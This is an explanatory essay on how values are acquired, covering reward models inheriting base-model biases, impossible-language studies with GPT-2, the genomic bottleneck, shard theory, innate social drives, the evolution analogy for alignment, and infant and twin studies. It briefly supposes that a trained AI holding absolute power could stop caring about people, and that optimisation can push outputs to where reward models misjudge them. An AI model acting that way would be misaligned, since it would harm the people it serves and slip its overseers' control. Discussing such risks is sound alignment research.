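Li and colleagues then taught four models the same 251,334 moral judgements in two ways. The first method trained the models to give the right answers. They soon judged 69% to 78% of new cases correctly, but the similarities between their internal representations stayed almost the same. The second method trained those similarities to match human ones, without training the answers. It improved the models' judgements only slightly but made them better at resisting disguised harmful requests, while the first method made them worse. Training on shuffled labels gave a small part of this benefit, so human moral categories can't explain all of it. Still, the same judgements led to quite different behaviour in new situations, depending on which part of the learner the training changed.

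### Love, freedom and the choice of base model

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model, called the base model, and training it further on comparisons made by humans. If the comparisons contained all the information the reward model needed, the choice of base model would make little difference to its values.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this on ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, along with 53 variations, about half of which asked for the worst thing. They then looked at how highly the models scored words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual achievement and independence, with words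 like "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "friends".

Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten top-scoring answers of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The order reversed when the question was about the worst thing. Among other moral words, Llama-based models favoured authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity.

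The difference existed before anyone trained a reward model. Llama and Gemma themselves gave different probabilities to the same words, even in versions trained only to predict text. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love". The gap mostly grew with model size, so scale alone doesn't seem to remove it.

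Different developers might have used different comparisons, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then remained. They then used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection. The gap shrank with more data, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it.

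That number may not hold in general. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen preferred communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and the gap between it and the other two remained after more than 100,000 comparisons. Another pair of reward models, trained by other researchers on more than 630,000 comparisons, still differed greatly, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve much of the base model.

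The most likely explanation is that few of the comparisons bear on whether love matters more than freedom. When people choose the better of two answers about cooking or computer code, their choices don't correct a learner's initial bias on that question. A larger data set probably contains more relevant comparisons, but a smaller one chosen to include them might work as well.

How much harm this error would do is a separate question. People value both love and freedom, and disagree about which matters more. A reward model that leans too far towards one is a much less serious failure than a mind without boredom. The test also used one-word answers, although earlier work found similar patterns in longer ones. But love and freedom are only two of the dimensions along which base models could differ, and developers would have to know about a bias before they could collect data to correct it.

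### Languages that no child learns

Children learn their first language as routinely as they learn values, and linguists have argued for decades about how much of the ability to learn language is innate. Noam Chomsky holds that people are born with a bias that makes some languages learnable and others impossible. He and others have claimed that language models learn impossible languages just as easily as real ones, and that we therefore can't learn anything from these models about how people learn.

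Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by training GPT-2, a small language model, from scratch on altered versions of the same English text. In some versions, they shuffled the words, either at random or by a fixed rule that depended on sentence length. In others, they shuffled words only within short stretches, or reversed all or part of each sentence. In two versions, the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural came four words, or four word pieces, after the verb. Linguists often say that no human language has grammatical rules based on counting like this.

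GPT-2 learned ordinary English best. Random shuffling was the hardest to learn, followed by shuffling that depended on sentence length. Shuffling within short stretches was easier, especially when the stretches were shorter. Reversal and counting made much less difference. GPT-2 learned to count to the right place for the marker, but it was better at predicting a marker that came straight after the verb. Kallini and colleagues suspect that the main reason is a bias towards information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together.

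Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. They point out that the model learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English. The hardest impossible language had no word order to learn, and the next hardest was really many random languages, one for each sentence length. They argue that the model's successes show it lacks human biases, and that its failures prove nothing because any learner will find some things hard.

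Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the GPT-2 study, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that every altered language was harder than English, though some only slightly. They add that people may not meet Chomsky's standard either, since volunteers in a 2003 experiment learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. But *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes an experiment in which Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages, could not learn rules that ignored sentence structure in an invented language, and neither could the control groups.

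Attempts to extend the GPT-2 result to other languages have had mixed results. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that GPT-2 mostly learns real languages more easily than impossible versions of them, but does not cleanly separate all real languages from all impossible ones. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. GPT-2 did better on the real language in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Their training set-up differed from the earlier one in several technical ways, which might explain the disagreement, but as they say, a test of a learner's biases shouldn't depend on such details.

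The best-controlled of these experiments used invented languages with only six symbols. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) wove several sequences together so that the symbols just before a given one were no help in predicting it. They compared these with the same sequences placed one after another, which contained the same total amount of information. GPT-2 eventually learned every language almost perfectly, but it took longer with the woven ones, and longer still as the useful symbols moved further away. DeBERTa, which learns by filling in blanks with text visible on both sides, learned both kinds equally easily. Whether weaving made a language harder to learn therefore depended on the learner, though the two models differ in other ways too, so seeing text on both sides may not be the reason.

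### The same experiment with values

A comparable experiment would teach several learners both a human value system and altered versions of it. The altered versions would have to be as complex as the original, or Bowers and Mitchell's objection would apply. Wynn and colleagues' text-length task is a start, but text length is far simpler than morality.

One way to match complexity is to keep the form of a rule and change which fact it depends on. People usually excuse accidental harm more readily than deliberate harm, whatever the time of day. An altered rule could treat harm done at night more leniently than harm done by day, deliberate or not. If half the cases in the data are accidents and half happen at night, independently of each other, the two rules are equally long and equally informative. A learner with no relevant bias should find them equally easy to learn.

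The learners could include people, language models that have read ordinary text, and untrained networks that see each case only as a list of coded features. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to also vary the networks' built-in biases. For one task, they tuned some of the mathematical functions inside a transformer, the standard design for language models. They then froze those functions and trained new networks from scratch on that task and on others. On some arithmetic tasks, the tuned design learned two to three times as fast as the standard one, but it was often worse on unrelated tasks. The same procedure could show whether a design tuned to one moral rule also helps with others, or with the altered versions.

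If people and language models found the human rule easier but untrained networks did not, the advantage would probably come from human experience or human writing. If untrained networks also found it easier, and still did when the researchers coded the cases differently, human values would have some simplicity that doesn't depend on living among people. The researchers would need to measure learning speed and final accuracy separately, since GPT-2 learned the woven languages slowly but did eventually learn them. They should also let the learners choose actions, because one learner's mistakes can be much more serious than another's even when their accuracy is the same.

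The language models' results would be the hardest to interpret. Their training text contains many discussions of accidents and blame, so a preference for the human rule might only reflect that exposure. A researcher could get around this by rewriting the training text so that its characters blame and forgive one another by the altered rule, much as Kallini and colleagues rewrote English. That would take far more work than shuffling words, because blame and forgiveness affect what people do next, so the rest of each story would have to change too.

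## How a small genome could produce human values

Every adult who holds human values was once a baby who did not, and some critics of the complexity argument build their case on this fact. Their argument has three premises:

1. People reliably come to hold human values.
2. The genome supplies little of the content of those values.
3. The rest comes from learning that resembles machine learning.

Therefore, learning of that kind can produce human values. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, and Alex Turner have defended a similar claim. Pope thinks the way people form values is not very complex and doesn't rely on principles very different from those of deep learning.

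Studies of children, twins and different societies provide evidence about the first premise, while the other two depend on what a genome can hold and how brains learn. The second premise is also ambiguous because "little" may mean few bits or little influence on how the values turn out, and a short piece of code can have a lot of influence.

### What 775 megabytes can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries at most 2 bits, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A brain's wiring would take up far more. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, assumed a brain of 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a list of all the connections needs

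10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

This is about 460 terabytes, or 600,000 times what the genome can hold. (A tiny roundworm, *C. elegans*, is in the opposite position. A full table of the connections among its 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million.)

So the human genome can't list the brain's connections, but it could still hold a lot of information about values. Yudkowsky's imaginary specification of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes. If 99.9% of the genome dealt with livers, bones and everything else besides values, the remaining 0.1% would have room for 775 such specifications. The genome's size therefore leaves open whether it contains a description of what people should care about.

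### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Zador's conclusion goes against the second premise. He argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. The genome encodes such behaviour in rules for wiring the brain. A rule as short as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a network of any size, though probably not a very interesting one. Natural selection tested the real rules on quadrillions of animals, so on this account much of the learning happened before an individual's life began. Zador calls the limit on how much information the genome can pass on the "genomic bottleneck". He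 suspects that it helps, because rules general enough to fit through it are more likely to work in new situations.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built an artificial version. They briefly trained a large network on a task, then trained a much smaller network to reproduce its weights. The small network, which represents the genome, takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They used these outputs as the large network's new starting weights and repeated the cycle, 500 times for handwritten digits.

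A small network with 1,973 parameters produced a digit-reading network with 636,010, about 322 times as many. Before any further training, the large network read 94% of the digits correctly, compared with 98% after full training and 10% for guessing. When the small network had 613 parameters, a 1,038-fold compression, the large one still read 79% correctly. On small colour photographs in ten categories, a 92-fold compression gave 76%, compared with 89% after full training. In the video game BeamRider, the initial score stayed excellent up to a compression of about 3,500-fold.

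The most interesting result came from a simulated cheetah rewarded for moving forward, although the main compression there was only 4.9-fold. After ordinary training, the cheetah often tumbled on its head or slid on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. With networks that had passed through the bottleneck, it ran normally and adapted sooner when the researchers raised gravity by half. However, a bottleneck trained on digits did not help with pictures of clothing, and for the photographs, compression gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, in recurrent networks, a small generator can match direct training with far more compressible weights.

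These experiments don't model evolution realistically, because the weights that the large network learns feed back into its "genome", as if children inherited what their parents had learned. But they do show how much skill a small code can carry, which undermines any argument that the genome must contain little because it is small.

But these skills use inputs that have a fixed location, so the code can refer to them in advance. The top left pixel, for example, always arrives at the same input unit. Many values concern things that have no fixed location, such as fairness and friendship.

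### Pointing at a concept that does not exist yet

Turner has a better argument for the second premise that doesn't depend on size. He imagines engineers who want an AI to value trees. They expect it to learn a concept of a tree much like ours, and they want to attach its goals to that concept. But before training, nobody knows which parts of the network will encode the concept, or how, so the engineers can't write code to look for it.

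A baby has no concept of death, and when one forms, it probably won't form at a predictable place in the brain. So the genome can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. Turner infers that it also can't directly detect when someone is thinking about their family, seeking power, cheating on a partner or being swindled. The genome can use the senses, because nerve cells from the eye arrive at predictable places, so a hardwired circuit could recognise something like a cute face and trigger a reward.

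Turner doubts that learned concepts end up in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. In Turner's account, the brains of people blind from birth divide up their functions very differently, so their concept of a person would be somewhere else, and a circuit connected to the usual place would miss it. If such a circuit were the reason people care about one another, people blind from birth should lack something important, and Turner doesn't believe they do.

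He concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

1. The genome has overcome the problem in a way that engineers could copy.
2. The genome has overcome it in a way that they can't copy.
3. The genome can't directly reach most of the concepts that matter to people.

Turner believes the third. He put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events at under 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%. He thinks either the first or the third would matter enormously for alignment. If engineers can copy the genome's solution, they can hope to attach an AI's goals to its concepts. If there is no solution to copy, people came to care about their families through only crude rewards, and an AI might not need precise ones either.

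The argument limits what genes could wire directly, but it leaves plenty of room for them to influence values indirectly. One commenter pointed out that political attitudes are partly heritable, though no gene contains the concept of a political party. Turner replied that mathematical ability also seems to be heritable, and that genes could affect it by changing how certain brain regions learn.

### From a sip of juice to a value

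If the genome can't attach a reward to a concept, something else has to. In 2022, Pope and Turner proposed an explanation they call shard theory, which they illustrate with a baby who likes juice.

A baby happens to suck on a juice pouch. Sugar reaches its tongue, and an innate circuit produces a reward. Through credit assignment, the brain then strengthens whatever activity led to the reward, in this case the activity that brought the pouch to the baby's mouth. The baby was looking at the pouch at the time, so it becomes more likely to grab a pouch when it sees one.

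A standard learning rule puts this in numbers. Let v be the strength of the baby's pull towards grabbing when a pouch is in view. It starts at 0, and each sip moves it a fifth of the way towards the reward, which is 1:

v ← v + 0.2(1 − v).

After one sip v is 0.2, and after five it is about 0.67. In the bath, where no pouch has ever appeared, the pull is still 0. So far the baby has a habit that depends on its surroundings, which is hardly enough to say that it values juice.

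One day the pouch is behind the baby. The baby turns round, sees it and gets a sip, which strengthens turning round too. Meanwhile, the baby has been learning to predict what it will see, and its world model comes to include pouches that stay where they are when nobody is looking. Reward now also strengthens thoughts about where the juice is. Eventually the child only has to think of a pouch in the kitchen to go there, even by a route it has never taken.

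Pope and Turner call such a set of learned tendencies a shard. A child has many shards, each active only in some situations. If the child's grandmother arrives while the child is walking to the kitchen, one shard pushes the child towards the juice and another towards the front door, and the stronger one in that situation usually determines what the child does.

For a child to come to want juice, the genome only has to supply a detector for sugar. It doesn't have to locate the concept of juice, because credit assignment strengthens whatever was active before the reward, wherever that is in the brain. The child ends up wanting juice, not the reward signal. Similarly, most adults would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure if it killed someone they love.

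*Shard Theory*, a review of the psychology and neuroscience, found that the theory's emphasis on context fits what researchers know about conditioning. But the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. For example, a child who hears that the juice has gone bad may stop wanting it without taking another sip. The theory is also much more convincing about simple desires, such as wanting juice, than about moral values such as justice. Turner says he can so far explain only parts of how people become kind.

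Other people probably supply many of a child's rewards. *Value Internalization* (2024) studies how an agent could acquire values through social reward and then act on them independently. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) explores the role of social learning and of conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself, as money does. But a parent's smile can teach a baby only if the baby already finds it rewarding. Either the baby has learned to value the smile because it comes with milk and warmth, or the genome has to encode more about other people than a sugar detector would require.

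### Bodily signals and stand-ins

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thinks Turner's argument overlooks the order in which things evolved. Organisms without neurons find food and avoid danger, so the genome had circuits for regulating these behaviors long before there was a cortex. Evolution could then connect the newer parts of the brain to these older circuits through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, which includes signals such as hunger and a racing heart.

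According to Kulveit, the cortex learns partly by predicting these signals, so its concepts are tied to them from the start. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon triggers the evolutionarily old chemistry of fear. The genome doesn't have to specify how to find the concept of an armed stranger, because the brain learns to link that concept to a signal the genome can already use.

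Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract ideas. Even so, both he and Kulveit think that learning connects innate signals to concepts, and Kulveit said it was unclear whether to call that direct or indirect. They differ on how rich the innate signals are. This matters because richer signals mean that more of the content comes from the genome.

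Another reply starts from imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows the first large moving thing that stays close by, which is nearly always its mother. The innate detector is crude, but while it guides the chick, the chick learns in detail what its mother looks like, and after that it follows only her. The commenter who proposed this calls it "proxy matching", because a simple innate stand-in only has to pick out the right learned concept for a short time early in life. Sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy might develop in a similar way, through cues such as faces, tone of voice and how long someone holds a gaze.

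Proxy matching fails predictably. A chick that sees a person or a glider at the critical time may follow that instead of its mother. Proxy matching therefore produces reliable values only if early life is normal, and much of the information about the target comes from the mother's presence.

Turner answered that a chick can see a large moving object, so imprinting doesn't involve an inaccessible concept. He asked what stand-in could match "someone is cheating me" reliably enough to explain how strongly people feel about cheats. That is a fair demand, and a list of facial cues doesn't meet it.

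### Hundreds of lines that nobody has written

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has made the most detailed attempt to explain how a small genome could produce human values. He divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out more or less random and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies, including the innate drives. In his 2024 post *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he proposed how the two could work together to make people care about one another.

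His first example is how people react to spiders. A circuit in the brainstem responds to small skittering shapes by making the body tense. Elsewhere in the brain, a predictor learns which thoughts tend to accompany this reaction and then triggers it when those thoughts return, which is why someone can shudder on hearing that there is a spider behind them. If the person was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared, the predictor could easily learn to associate the reaction with her. But the brainstem also forces attention onto the spider, so the predictor learns to associate the reaction with spiders instead.

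The innate circuits react to people's faces, voices and ways of walking, and a predictor extends the reaction to the thought of a person. Byrnes suggests that this reaction briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings, so any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is probably the other person's. The Steering Subsystem can treat it as such, even though the genome doesn't specify where the cortex keeps its ideas about other people's feelings.

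An innate circuit could then make a friend's pleasure rewarding and an enemy's pleasure unpleasant. Byrnes thinks the same circuit would make people want to be liked. It responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about you, so it largely rewards their pleasure at the thought of you.

Byrnes is very confident about the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the predictors. He feels fairly good about the role of attention, but describes the particular social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a paper version that he last revised in May, still presents the answer as a sketch. In November 2025 he named two of the proposed drives, Sympathy Reward in *Social drives 1* and Approval Reward in *Social drives 2*. A reader of the second post objected that a desire for approval can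 keep people enforcing a norm but can't explain why they started, especially with harmless offences such as bad clothes. Byrnes thought this was a good objection and suggested a first stage in which social patterns arise from non-social causes.

In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes guesses that the innate drives that matter for AI safety, such as those behind compassion, amount to hundreds of lines of pseudocode, and says that nobody knows what those lines are. At 40 characters each, 300 lines would come to 12,000 bytes, about one part in 65,000 of the genome's capacity. This is only a rough indication of size, because a single line of pseudocode can name an operation, such as detecting a face, that takes a lot of machinery to carry out.

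If Byrnes is right, the genome supplies few bits about how to treat other people, but those bits are crucial. He finds it almost absurd to credit parents with turning children into kind adults, because he thinks evolution deserves most of the credit. He is also puzzled that Pope and his co-author Nora Belrose take comfort in the simplicity of the innate drives, since a simple solution doesn't help anyone who doesn't know what it is. In *Reward Function Design*, he says that human social instincts seem to prove that some reward function leads to agents that aren't ruthless. The general principle that makes these instincts work is still an open question.

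### Short rewards, long values

It may seem that a reward function of a few hundred lines can only produce values of about the same length. It can't limit them in that way, because experience adds information. Let A be the learning algorithm, including the brain's initial wiring, R the reward function, E everything the learner experiences and V the values it ends up with. If A, R and E together determine V, then

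K(V) ≤ K(A) + K(R) + K(E) + c,

where c covers the instructions for putting the parts together. However short R is, the bound is loose if E is large.

Part of what people care about comes from E. Identifying one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits, so listing the fifty people someone loves most takes roughly 1,650 bits. The genome doesn't contain this list. It may contain a drive that makes people love whoever looks after them, in which case whom they love depends partly on who looked after them.

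Byrnes illustrates the point with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its reward function is just +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but the trained network's judgements about which positions are good contain millions of bits. AlphaZero shows how a small reward function can lead to a large result, but it is a weaker example of Kolmogorov complexity. Because it needs no games from outside, a fairly short program with the rules, the learning algorithm and a seed for the random numbers could recreate the entire network, given enough time. Humans also learn from childhood experiences, which no short program is likely to recreate.

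Byrnes also points out that if the reward's sign were reversed, the same program would learn to be superhumanly good at losing. The person he was arguing with thought this example was unrepresentative and expected brains to tolerate changes to their rewards much better. Reversing the sign is about the biggest possible mistake in a reward function, so the example shows that the reward matters but not how precise it has to be.

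This weakens one argument on each side. Complex adult values don't imply that engineers would have to write anything complex, since most of the information might come from the world. But a simple set of innate drives doesn't mean that human values are simple, or that an AI with the same drives and a very different upbringing would develop human values.

### Ice cream and contraception

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that training can't be relied on to produce the intended values. Natural selection favoured only inclusive genetic fitness, but it produced people who use contraception and love ice cream, which has more sugar, salt and fat together than anything their ancestors ate. An AI's goals, they argue, would be related to its training in a similarly complicated and unpredictable way. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* illustrates the gap between what selection favoured and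 what people want with an offer that hardly anyone would accept, which is to die now and have your atoms used to spread your genes as effectively as possible.

Pope thinks the analogy says roughly nothing about how hard it is to align an AI, because it confuses different levels of learning.

| What the level does | In people | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
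| Stores what the learner has learned | Connectome, the connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activations | Activations |

Evolution changes the genome, while training an AI changes its weights, which correspond to the connectome. What one generation's connectomes store is lost when that generation dies. So when people today behave differently from their ancestors, they are new systems that have learned from different data. Two such systems will usually differ much more than one trained system's behavior changes when it meets a new situation.

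On this view, people come to want ice cream because their innate circuits produce a reward when they eat it. The lesson for developers is to avoid rewarding an AI for doing bad things, though Pope admits that this isn't easy, particularly when the reward function is itself a learned network whose exact shape nobody knows. Evolution couldn't have made our ancestors value genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, but an AI will probably have a concept of human values during its training.

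One reply compares a training run to a human lifetime rather than to evolution, which then corresponds to the whole field of AI research. Even so, people don't simply value whatever maximises their future rewards. For example, a person might choose their child's life over a button that gives endless pleasure. A similar gap between values and reward would be less reassuring in an AI if the reward were the only thing its developers could control.

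Pope's account is also incomplete. Someone who had eaten only wild food all their life would probably like ice cream at first taste, before learning anything about it. Evolution shaped their reward circuit on fruit, honey and meat, but the circuit would give ice cream a very high score even though it falls outside that range. Reward models trained on human comparisons can fail in much the same way when optimisation leads to outputs far from their training data. So Pope seems right that we can learn little from modern tastes about how a trained AI's values will generalise, but those tastes illustrate how a fixed reward can misjudge new options.

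*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique by an AI company, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. The evolution analogy does have this weakness, because it gives a reason to expect some gap between training and values but no way to calculate its size.

### Does a brain learn like a machine?

If evolution is the wrong comparison and the third premise is true, childhood may be a better one. Pope thinks brains and leading AI systems closely resemble each other because both learn mostly by predicting what they will observe, and use a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning to direct what they do. He does not think it is a coincidence that evolution and engineers arrived at similar designs.

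In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes lists differences between brains and language models that he thinks matter for safety. A language model that has learned to predict text can generate text directly from its predictions. A child can learn to predict the sound of a word, but that prediction doesn't translate simply into the tongue and lip movements needed to say it. Byrnes argues that children imitate people because they want to. Brains also keep expectations separate from desires, while a newly pretrained language model has no obvious distinction between the two. And a brain changes its connections as it thinks about a hard problem, while the language models he was describing kept their weights fixed.

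These differences limit what the argument from childhood can prove, though Byrnes doesn't claim that they make alignment harder. The argument applies best to a machine that learns as a brain does, and nobody can yet write the reward function for such a machine. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* similarly argues that AI research in general has largely mastered network designs and learning rules but has hardly explored which training signals to use. Language models resemble brains less closely, and any human values they have may come more from human writing than from anything like human drives.

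The conclusion may not hold even for a machine with a brain's learning algorithm, because children grow up among people who can say no to them, and the machine might not. One critic doubted that someone who had always held absolute power, and had learned that they could end any conflict by destroying the other side, would care much about anyone else. Another commenter agreed that this was likely, but pointed out that some parents are very loving despite having far more power than their children, and that many people care about their pets or campaign for animal rights. These cases show that kindness doesn't always depend on equality, but the parents and animal lovers all learned to be kind before they had much power over anyone.

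## What children, twins and different societies show about acquiring values

The argument from childhood works only if people reliably acquire human values, and whether they do depends on how specifically those values are described. Nichols (2026) notes in *Moral Learning* that virtually every culture has moral prohibitions, but that cultures disagree about whom and what these prohibitions cover. The Mbuti of central Africa think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to take from outsiders. Parts of Korea absolutely forbid marriage between first cousins, while Saudi Arabia permits it. In parts of south India, a woman may marry her mother's brother's son but not her mother's sister's son.

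Nearly every child develops morals, but which ones depends a good deal on where the child grows up. Children have to learn the south Indian marriage rule, for example, because it isn't in their genes. An account of how people acquire values has to explain both what everyone's values have in common and how each child learns the local version.

A few reactions appear too early to owe much to teaching. Newborns cry more at a recording of another newborn's cry than at an older baby's cry, a computer-made cry or equally loud white noise. Other mammals have similar reactions. In a 1964 experiment that Nichols describes, most of the rhesus monkeys went hungry rather than pull a chain that delivered food to them and an electric shock to a monkey in a nearby cage. This looks like an innate aversion to signs of distress, which is very different from an opinion about who behaved well.

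### Helpers and hinderers

For a while, babies seemed to have such opinions too. In the best-known experiment, *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007), babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try and fail to climb a hill. Sometimes a second shape pushed it up from below, and sometimes a third pushed it back down. When the babies were then offered the helper and the hinderer, all 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. If babies chose at random, all 12 would pick the helper about once in 4,000 tries.

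The babies also preferred the helper to a neutral shape, and a neutral shape to the hinderer. They stopped making these judgements when the researchers took the eyes off the shapes, according to the Associated Press' *Babies can tell helpers from hurters* (2007). HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the capacity to judge others by how they treat third parties is "universal and unlearned". The psychologist David Lewkowicz objected at the time that babies get a great deal of social experience in their first six months, so the experiment could not show that the capacity is unlearned.

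Others doubted that the babies were judging anyone. In the original experiment, a live puppet show, the climber bounced when it reached the top of the hill, which it did only with the helper. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Scarf and colleagues moved the bounce to the bottom, and the babies chose the hinderer instead. Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that the babies' choices depend on whether the climber looks towards the top, because a baby who can't tell what the climber wants can't tell who is helping. When she set the two cues against each other, the babies' choices depended on the climber's gaze rather than the bounce.

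The more serious problem is that two later studies did not replicate the preference for helpers. For *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) followed detailed advice from Hamlin and tested 32 babies, of whom 16 chose the helper. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, reports the results of ManyBabies 4, a study run jointly by 37 laboratories. They tested 1,018 babies aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, and 567 gave usable data. Of those who saw the climber, 49.3% chose the helper. In a control version, where the shapes pushed a lifeless object, 55.9% chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%.

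Hamlin helped lead this project and saw it through, although it called her own work into question. Michael Frank, a co-author, sets out two possible explanations in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). The 2007 result may have been a false positive, or the films that ManyBabies 4 used instead of a live show may have been bad, perhaps because they were too fast. Testing a thousand babies doesn't rule out the second explanation, because they all saw the same set of films. Frank finds that explanation not much more encouraging, since it would mean that a group of experts tried to design a film that brings out the effect and failed. Bloom seems less troubled. In an interview with Folhapress, *'É surpreendente quanto os bebês parecem entender sobre moralidade', diz pesquisador* (2026), he still says that babies systematically tend to choose the good character.

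The wider literature gives him some support. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* pools 181 results from 4,036 children up to the age of 32 months and estimates that 64% prefer the character who helps, comforts or shares fairly. It found no sign of publication bias, but effects were smaller in larger studies, and results differed depending on whether the children saw a live show or a film. If the true rate is 64%, a group of 12 children would produce the original result of 12 out of 12 only about once in 200 studies. A rate of 64% is also modest, since it is what we would see if 28% of babies firmly preferred helpers and the rest picked at random.

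Hamlin has since looked for the preference in much younger babies. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues showed five-day-old babies pairs of looping films, one friendly and one unfriendly, and the babies looked longer at the friendly one. Hamlin argues in UBC's *Kindness counts—even to a five-day-old baby* that they are very unlikely to have learned this entirely from experience, because babies of that age sleep most of the time and can't see far. That seems right, though it is odd that a preference found at five days was absent at six months in a much larger sample. Looking longer at something is also not the same as approving of it. But a small bias in attention could still matter a lot, as it does when a chick imprints on its mother.

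Even babies who can tell helping from hindering may not be making a moral judgement. Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) found in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* that infants take help as evidence that the helper is close to that particular recipient, not that the helper is kind in general. Knowing who is close to whom is useful, and inferring it doesn't require any view about how people should behave.

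The evidence is much firmer in the second year. The psychologist Felix Warneken dropped clothespins and knocked over books in front of 24 toddlers, sometimes by accident and sometimes on purpose. Tehran Times' *Study shows babies try to help* reports that every toddler offered help within seconds, but only when he seemed to need it, and that he never asked for help or thanked them. According to *When revealed after the fact, selfish intentions undermine prosocial actions in 5-year-olds*, by the age of three children also protest when somebody treats another person badly, and report it. But an 18-month-old has been receiving help since birth. So the clearest signs of human values appear after children have had plenty of time to learn from experience, and earlier signs are faint or disputed.

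### What twin studies measure

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that shard theory, the theory that most values grow out of a few crude innate rewards, is close to a "blank slate" view and conflicts with decades of research on twins. A 2015 analysis that he cites combined 2,748 papers on 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. On average, genetic differences explained 49% of the variation between people, and growing up in the same family typically explained very little.

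The method compares identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Let r_I be the correlation between identical twins on some trait and r_F the correlation between fraternal twins. In the simplest version,

genes = 2(r_I − r_F),

shared environment = 2r_F − r_I,

everything else = 1 − r_I.

If a trait correlates at 0.5 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins, genes account for half of its variation and the shared home for none. The other half comes from experiences that only one twin had, chance events in development and measurement error. Critics dispute the method's assumption that families and schools don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

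Researchers have used twin studies to examine several traits close to values. In the 1980s Philippe Rushton and colleagues gave questionnaires about altruism to 573 pairs of adult twins. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006) used parents' ratings of how helpful and considerate their children were in more than 9,000 pairs of twins. John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing (2005) analysed the politics of American twins, and Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) studied seven-year-old twins whose teachers rated them as extremely callous and unemotional.

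| Trait | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism, adults (Rushton and colleagues) | 50% | about 0% | 50% |
| Helpfulness at age 2 (Knafo and Plomin) | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| Helpfulness at age 7 (Knafo and Plomin) | 61% | 3% | 36% |
| Political conservatism, adults (Alford and colleagues) | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| Party affiliation, adults (Alford and colleagues) | 14% | 41% | 45% |
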